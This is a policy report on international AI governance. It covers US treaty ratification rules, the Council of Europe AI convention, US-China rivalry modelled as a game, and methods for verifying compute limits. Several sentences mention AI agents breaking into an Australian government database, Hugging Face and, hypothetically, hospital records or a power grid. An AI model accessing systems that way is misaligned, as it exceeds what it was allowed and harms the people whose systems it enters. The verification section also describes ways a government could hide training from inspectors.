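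Under the US Constitution, a president who wants to ratify an AI treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

The procedure can decide whether an agreement takes effect. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, but the treaty failed because it was five votes short of the required two-thirds. In 1993 the Senate had voted by the same margin for NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. NAFTA took effect because the president had submitted it to both houses of Congress as an ordinary bill. Lawyers call this a congressional-executive agreement, and it needs only a majority in each house, although senators can usually block an ordinary bill that has fewer than 60 supporters.

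A president can also make some agreements alone if existing law provides the power to carry them out. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. To allow this, American negotiators had kept the agreement's emissions targets from being legally binding, and on the last day of the talks they insisted on changing a "shall" to a "should". Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the agreement twice.

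An exchange of AI incident reports might be possible by the same route. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the US could agree to a limit on training this way, because no federal statute clearly allows the government to stop a company from training a model.

The Senate rule therefore pushes American negotiators towards promises the government can already keep, which are usually shallow. It also gives other countries a reason to doubt that the United States will ratify what it signs. But it doesn't explain the present deadlock, since the Trump administration has not sought an AI treaty.

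### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states. Its governments began considering an AI treaty in 2019. A feasibility study the following year discussed a framework convention, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes as an "umbrella document". Such a treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them.

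Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the study's reasons for considering this form: detailed duties could be premature, states would be more willing to commit, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Abbott and Snidal had found similar advantages in soft law.

Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, joined the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). China did not take part.

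#### The dispute over private companies

The negotiators' most important disagreement was over private companies. The first public draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities by public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. According to Stoyanova, a new draft in July 2023 dropped both the coverage of private actors and the individual rights.

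The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each state to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, those measures can be voluntary.

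The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives parties much room to decide how to cover companies, as the three declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database show. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. It welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" (quoted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*).

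Some critics said the involvement of countries such as the United States had weakened the text. Stoyanova reports this view but cautions that the governments' positions are confidential, so any one country's influence is hard to document. The outcome is at least consistent with the trade-off between membership and depth. The organisers wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join, and the duties became less specific during the negotiations.

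#### What states must do

The treaty's main duties are these:

- States must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights and to protect democratic processes, equality and privacy.
- They must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate".
- They must give people affected by AI a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision.
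- They must appoint independent national bodies to oversee compliance.
- They must report to the other members within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

Suppose a government office uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit. The state would have to make sure that the office documented the system, that rejected applicants could learn enough to challenge the decision, and that an authority would hear their complaints. A private bank using similar software to refuse loans would face the same requirements only if its government chose to impose them.

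States can often meet these duties with laws they already have, because the treaty requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures. Its drafters did not intend it to create new human rights obligations. Members must settle disagreements about what the treaty requires through negotiation or other peaceful means. A member can leave with about three months' notice.

Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the treaty's principles and duties "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement. Stoyanova is more hopeful, arguing that abstract duties are not necessarily weak and that the treaty's principles could guide the development of human rights law. That could make the treaty more useful over time, particularly in Europe, where people can already take governments to the European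 Court of Human Rights. It would help less in the United States, which is outside the court's jurisdiction.

#### Exemptions for security and research

States do not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It does cover ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. Each government makes the first judgment about what its security requires, which is a weakness. SecurityWeek points out that a government can describe almost anything as a security matter when international tensions are high.

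The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's patient records might therefore fall under the treaty, but training a more capable model normally would not.

#### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen signatories are members of the organisation, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The Biden administration signed for the United States on the day the treaty opened. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit ended with its non-binding statement. No EU country has signed separately.

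The treaty was not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification on 23 October. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if the other four had arrived on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

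The order of events fits the argument about depth, since the only party to have ratified already had a detailed AI law it could use to carry out the treaty. One case does not prove much, and the other signatories' parliaments may have had more urgent business. But a treaty this flexible should have been easy to ratify, so the lack of ratifications is a bad sign for stricter treaties.

#### Why it does not limit frontier development

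The convention would not limit frontier development even if every signatory ratified it. It sets no threshold for training compute or dangerous capabilities, and it does not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. States must consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, but they don't have to impose one, and the provision does not cover the development of more capable models.

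If the United States ratified the treaty, the research exemption would mostly cover a laboratory training a new model in California. Once the model was on sale, the federal government could argue that voluntary measures such as the September accord were its way of addressing the risks. The government might have to strengthen oversight of its own agencies' use of AI, but it would not have to restrict OpenAI or Anthropic.

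China cannot currently join the treaty. States that did not help negotiate it can join only by invitation after it enters into force, and every existing party has to consent.

### The American case against global governance

The Trump administration objects to international governance of AI in general, not only to particular texts. US officials argue that international bodies would be slow and bureaucratic and that authoritarian governments could gain influence over them. They also argue that AI rules should be made at home and that central control would hold back innovation.

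The Council of Europe's experience gives some support to the argument about bureaucracy, since its AI treaty was still not in force seven years after work began. But international rules do not require a central regulator, and the treaty leaves supervision to national bodies. A limit on frontier development would need more than national supervision, because states would want some way to check on one another.

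The usual reply to the sovereignty objection is that a treaty binds only states that choose to accept it. The United States has accepted intrusive treaties before. In 1997 the Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into American chemical plants. Other countries have sovereignty to protect too. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, Australians had no say over the American rules under which OpenAI had built it. Still, a government can reasonably worry more about a treaty on AI than about one on chemical weapons, because AI matters much more to the economy and inspectors might see valuable trade secrets.

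The worry about authoritarian influence is the hardest to answer. Governments can reduce the danger through their choice of forum. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and the convention's members can keep out countries they distrust. But an agreement on frontier models that excludes China would leave out many of the leading developers. If China joins, it will have a say in the rules, but they will also restrict it. The United States accepted a similar bargain when it negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Staying away also has a drawback, because other governments then write the texts without American help.

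Whether an agreement would slow innovation depends on what it requires. Reporting incidents would take a large company little time. A limit on capabilities would deliberately slow development, and people disagree about it mainly because they disagree about the danger. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats" in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had complained in February that the UN's AI dialogue kept up an atmosphere of fear. Some delay is worth accepting if Guterres is right about the danger, but if Kratsios is right, delay mostly means that people wait longer for better medicine and cheaper services.

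The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards, so at least some AI companies don't consider all such standards harmful. Their support doesn't show that the standards would be harmless, because rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, as Vice President Vance argued in Paris.

Many European politicians favour more international law. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The vote is only rough evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution dealt mostly with the use of AI in European institutions. The resolution also does not oblige anyone to negotiate a treaty.

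### Could a treaty keep up with AI?

Another objection is that any rule written now would soon be obsolete. The Council of Europe published the first draft of its convention five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Detailed technical limits in a treaty written then might well have applied to the wrong systems. The EU's fixed threshold for training compute has the same weakness.

The usual way to keep a treaty up to date is to separate the parts that should last from those that will need changing. The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer contained few specific duties. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of named chemicals. Its members can tighten those limits by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits apply even to members that voted against them. An AI treaty could work similarly, with a lasting duty to control dangerous models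 and a technical annex that defines which models it covers.

The Council of Europe's convention has only part of this design. Its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, but an amendment to the convention itself takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government could block a change indefinitely. That is tolerable for general principles about human rights, but it would not work for a compute threshold that might need revising every year.

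A treaty on frontier models would probably need majority voting on its technical limits, as in the Montreal Protocol. The United States accepted that arrangement for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but an administration that rejects global governance would be much less willing to let other countries outvote it on what American AI companies may build.

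## How does rivalry between the US and China affect agreement?

A limit on frontier AI would mostly restrict companies in the United States and China, and each government has reason to fear that if it held back, the other would keep going. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. They agreed that their officials would discuss AI risks and warn each other about incidents, but they did not agree to limit any model. Days before their November meeting, the US government tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese developers use.

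### How much a treaty would cover without them

The UN panel estimates that the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If every country except these two joined a treaty limiting what companies may train on those machines, it would cover about 10% of that computing power. If China joined too, it would cover 25%.

With the US but without China, the treaty could cover 85%, but that would probably not last. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind" the best Western ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies carried on, the Chinese companies could soon be ahead, so no American government is likely to sign on those terms.

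The shares of computing power also show where the machines are, not who uses them. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries' data centres, so a treaty would have to cover the customers of data centres as well as the data centres themselves.

### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a simple model. Each government can restrain its AI developers or let them race. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher numbers represent better results for the government concerned.

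| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3 each | US 0, China 5 |
| US races | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

Game theorists label these payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to cheat while the other side holds back), R = 3 (the reward when both hold back), P = 1 (the punishment when both race) and S = 0 (the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone).

If the two governments choose only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the US gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a declaration in favour of restraint does not change what either side gets from each choice.

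But governments deal with each other for decades, so one that cheats can lose something later. Suppose they play many rounds, each about as long as it takes to train a new generation of models. Each government shows restraint until it catches the other cheating, then races in every later round. Let δ (delta), between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one. Let k be the number of rounds in which a government profits from cheating before the other detects it.

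1. A government that always restrains gets R in every round. The weighted total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R / (1 − δ).
2. A government that cheats gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Its weighted total is [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ] / (1 − δ).
3. Restraint pays at least as well if R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If the other side detects cheating after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. If detection takes three rounds, δ³ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79.

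A government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.7 values permanent restraint at 3 / 0.3 = 10. Cheating is worth about 7.3 if the other side notices after one round and about 12.1 if it takes three, so the government would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second. The speed of detection can therefore matter as much as goodwill, which is why methods of checking compliance are important.

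A government might have a low δ because it expects the next administration in either country to abandon the deal. It might also believe that whoever first builds AI far more capable than people will gain a permanent advantage. In that case, there may be no later round in which to punish cheating, and inspections would help only if they caught it before it succeeded.

### If both would rather hold back

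All of this assumes that T is larger than R, meaning that a government would rather race than stop if its rival had stopped. A government that thought advanced AI might escape everyone's control could prefer to stop too, because its own models would also endanger it.

Lowering T from 5 to 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who are each tempted to chase a passing hare. A government now gets 3 if it and its rival both show restraint, and only 2 if it cheats. But it still gets 0 if it shows restraint alone, so it will race if it expects its rival to.

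The outcome depends on how much each government trusts the other to show restraint. If a government thinks its rival will do so with probability p, its own restraint is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice at any p.

In a stag hunt, regular talks and even a non-binding declaration can help a lot, because they make each side more confident that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, they do little unless each side can also detect cheating and respond to it.

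### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round never took place, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

| Meeting in 2026 | What official texts and announcements contain | What American officials added in speech |
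|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | An agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Trump's reluctance to add new guardrails |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | A plan to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and Xi's call for human control of AI | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI |

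The Beijing visit restarted the dialogue. China's foreign ministry confirmed the decision to hold talks on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In a television interview during the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised a protocol on best practices that would stop "non-state actors" from getting advanced models. But Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders signed nothing on AI in Beijing.

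Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the year's firmest commitments, because both governments put them in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Both establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

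Neither government defined what counts as an incident. The US had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It is unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). For example, it is unclear from the published texts whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The governments also haven't said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

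On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful because neither government could trust a shared limit without some idea of how the other tests its models. It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate round of talks they had promised for November.

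The best-known result of the Shenzhen summit is Bessent's spoken claim to CNBC, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In China's account, published by Xinhua's Russian-language service, Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but he did not announce a military agreement.

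Bessent's wording also varied. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much narrower category than "any military decisions". A drone that picks its own target is making a military decision, but few people would call a single strike a major military action. Negotiators would have to choose between the two versions in a written text. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

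BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement in Shenzhen but doesn't describe the guardrails. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. He may accept a few rules shared with China while opposing regulation in general, but without a text nobody can tell which rules he would accept.

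### Can the talks last?

American and Chinese officials have kept talks on other risks going despite their rivalry. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can survive if they are regular, narrow and of practical use to both sides. Political disputes can still interrupt them. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

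Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses more on institutional problems. It argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on what the leaders decide. This seems right, because even if Trump and Xi agree to warn each other about dangerous incidents, an official still has to decide quickly whether a particular failure is dangerous enough to report. Without a definition or clear authority, that official would probably wait.

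The September agreement is still worth having. An AI agent's attack on a foreign power grid could look like a deliberate attack by the agent's home government, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. A warning channel could carry that explanation without either country trusting the other on much else. It would not slow the development of AI. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders have rebuffed calls for a slowdown from within the American technology industry.

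### Two rival organisations

US and Chinese officials are talking to each other, but both governments are also gathering partners. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and by July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish it. The US launched Pax Silica, an initiative on technology supply chains, in December 2025. Tanner and colleagues describe both initiatives.

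| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | China, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai | The US State Department |
| Members | 29 signatories in July 2026 | 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands |
| Purpose | Cooperation on AI innovation, and a larger Chinese role in global governance | Secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths |
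| Obligations | An agreement to create an organisation, with no reported limits on AI models | A non-binding declaration, with no reported limits on AI models |

The Chinese project has the more formal legal basis, because an agreement that creates an international organisation normally binds the states that ratify it. But its members' duties may concern little more than money, meetings and voting. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the global South, at the same Shanghai conference, so the 29 signatories probably include China itself.

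Pax Silica is more commercial. In July the State Department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would confirm where shipments of chips and minerals came from and speed them through customs. The first trial is with Panama's ports. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

Neither group can currently limit frontier development, because each includes only one of the two main powers and neither appears to restrict models. They could still make a later agreement harder. A country that gets its computing equipment and training from China may hesitate to support rules drafted in Washington, and a country that depends on American chips may hesitate to support rules drafted in Beijing. But neither group requires its members to reject a wider treaty, and negotiating between two blocs might be easier than negotiating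 among 193 governments. The bigger problem is that Washington and Beijing would each have to accept rules they had not written alone.

### Chips and minerals

Export controls affect AI development more directly than any other part of the rivalry. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since 2022. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling one fairly advanced chip, Nvidia's H200. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the US for testing.

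By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. None had arrived by September. In November Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own supply. According to Fudan University's commentary, the cause was the American conditions, which made Chinese officials fear tampering and hidden access. Both explanations could be true. Chinese-made chips already accounted for more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, so buyers had an alternative to the American chips their government distrusted.

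Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

China has imposed export controls too, banning shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US before suspending the ban. These minerals are used in chips, optical equipment and weapons. The suspension was due to expire in late November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new American rules, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). A broader trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

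In principle, export controls could help the two countries agree. The US could offer to relax them in return for limits that China would otherwise refuse, and China could do the same with its controls on minerals. Fudan University's commentary calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether the two sides are sincere. It is much easier to check whether a shipment has arrived than whether a laboratory has changed its plans.

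But the American lead, which the controls are meant to protect, also gives the US less reason to bargain. If the US expects to stay ahead, mutual racing might be worth 2.5 to it instead of 1. It would then need a δ of at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5), or 0.8, to choose restraint, even if it expected China to catch it cheating after one round. If it expected detection to take three rounds, it would need about 0.93. The US, which has most of the computing power, is therefore harder to persuade than China. Bessent said in May that the US could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead", which explains its willingness to talk better than any willingness to accept a limit.

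The controls also make American safety proposals harder for China to trust. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the Beijing visit that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. If the same government proposed a shared limit on training, Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder whether it wanted to prevent a catastrophe or keep its lead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that more restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. That would gradually weaken the controls as a bargaining tool.

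Governments can misread each other too. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing attribute the latest restrictions to divisions inside the Trump administration. In the game, one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. A real agreement would need a milder response to a first breach, since the breach might come from one department's decision and not from a deliberate change in national policy.

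### Which game are they playing?

Xi describes something close to a stag hunt. In September he told Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*). Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, Berkowitz reports. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks sound more like a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments' statements at the UN Security Council showed a similar contrast.

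A government's statements that it prefers restraint are weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would also want its rival to believe them. China has less computing power, so it would also gain more from a pause that let it catch up. Racing doesn't settle the question either, since a government that expects its rival to race will do the same even if it would prefer that both stop. A public offer to stop at a particular level of capability if the other side also stopped, with inspections of both, would be much better evidence of a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Neither government is known to have made such an offer.

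The American position might fit neither game. If officials think that the dangers are exaggerated and that AI will bring huge benefits, they may prefer mutual racing (P) to mutual restraint (R). Better inspections would not help, because the US would not want the agreement even if China kept it perfectly. Trump's warnings about regulation are consistent with this, and he would have to see AI as more dangerous before he changed his position.

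The effect of rivalry probably depends on the subject. Neither country gains much from letting criminals use its models to attack banks, or from an AI starting a war by itself, so neither has much reason to cheat on an agreement to prevent these things. This helps explain why the 2026 talks made the most progress on subjects like these. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls for practical cooperation alongside competition, which looks most realistic on these subjects. Countries would probably be more tempted to break general limits on model capabilities, because the same advance that makes a model dangerous may also make it valuable to companies and armies.

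### Is the race overstated?

Some observers doubt that the two countries are competing for the same goal. Fudan University's commentary argues that Washington worries less about a Chinese OpenAI than about China finding a different way to turn AI into an industry. It cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found China ahead in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure, while American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's. China might be first to use AI throughout its economy without building the most capable model. Both countries could then do well, and a lag of a few months in model capability would matter less.

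In the game, a smaller gain from racing alone lowers the temptation to cheat. If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 5, restraint would hold with a discount factor (δ) of only 0.2 when detection took one round, and about 0.58 when it took three. Modestly overstating the winner's gain can therefore make a difficult agreement look impossible.

The commentary was written at a Chinese university by people with an obvious reason to play down the contest to build the most advanced AI. The figures can also be read in more than one way. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, which suggests a very close race. Chinese companies are also plainly trying to build better models, whatever else they do with them. Even a race that was exaggerated at first can become real if both governments believe in it and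 plan for it.

The American case for racing also has a weakness. Bessent has said that China is "substantially behind" in AI and "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the US could delay a dangerous model for a few months without losing its lead. Fear of being overtaken is a much better argument against delay if the gap is as small as the Arena scores suggest.

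## Could states check that others are keeping an AI agreement?

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check on one another, is meant to settle such doubts. Governments could start inspections and whistleblower programmes within about a year if they wanted to. Equipment that would let inspectors check a rival's data centres without learning its secrets is still years away.

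### What an inspector would need to know

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it notifies both governments first and lets them test the model before release. How hard it is to break this rule in secret depends on how many chips it takes. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the limit in a month, and 10,000 would need almost ten months.

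Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into parts. Companies would declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. The inspector would then check that:

- no large group of chips is missing from the declarations;
- the declared chips are not also doing undeclared work;
- the declared work really happened as described;
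- the resulting models meet the agreement's requirements, such as passing a test.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so improving the others does little to stop it.

### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A registry could record each chip from the factory to the data centre, where inspectors would count chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that this would take less than a year to set up.

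The registry would show how many chips each owner has and where the chips are. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use it to choose targets, but they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work. If one government had a million H100s in a single secret cluster, which is unlikely, it could reach the limit in three days.

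Sales records would not be enough to find advanced AI chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

A chip could also help to prove its location. A server at a known location sends it a coded message, and the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it could be, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that a network of several dozen servers might cost under $1 million over several years. The method would reveal only a rough location. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years, because a government with physical access to the chip might extract the secret key that identifies it.

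States can use satellites to look for data centres in other countries without permission. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is usual for a building of its size. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of power day and night too.

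A government that hid its chips would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings.

### What the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre still need to know what it is running. Current laws don't help much. Ansari points out that compute thresholds such as the EU's depend on figures that developers report themselves. In the brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the United Nations' scientific advisers warn that such reports cannot replace outside checks.

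Inspectors could account for how chips' time was used. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 4.5 million chip-days over 90 days, and a training run at the limit would use about 2.9 million. If inspectors can confirm that at least 36% of the time went on other work, too little remains for a violation at that site. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, they would have to account for 94%, and with 10²⁴, for more than 99%. They would also have to add up the unexplained time across sites, in case a company had split one training run between them.

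To confirm what a company says about a training run, inspectors could repeat small parts of it:

1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the code and data it used.
2. It seals these records with a digital fingerprint, so that it cannot change them later without leaving evidence.
3. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random and run them again on other computers.
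4. If the results match closely, the records are probably genuine.

Scher and Thiergart think this would take one to five years to develop. It would also require access to the company's most valuable secrets, including its code and the model's weights. The inspectors' computers would therefore have to sit in a data centre that both governments trusted, and report little more than whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues add that a company might forge convincing records, so inspectors would need further tests.

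More recent proposals try to make this practical in existing data centres. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests devices that copy the data passing between machines. Each government would then repeat the work on computers it trusted, and the two would compare results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence without a device on every chip. Neither method would find undeclared data centres.

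Inspectors who measured only power use and network traffic would learn fewer secrets. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could disguise training as ordinary use if it accepted, for example, a 20% loss of speed.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while far fewer have to work together to answer a user's question. Inspectors could have a data centre divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The inspectors would need to see the networking equipment but not the code, and Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within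 a year. Ansari is more doubtful because newer training methods need much less communication between chips. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, but the limit might not work for long.

Chips that measured their own use would be the most convenient solution. H100s already have counters, but their designers meant them for debugging, and software on the chip can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

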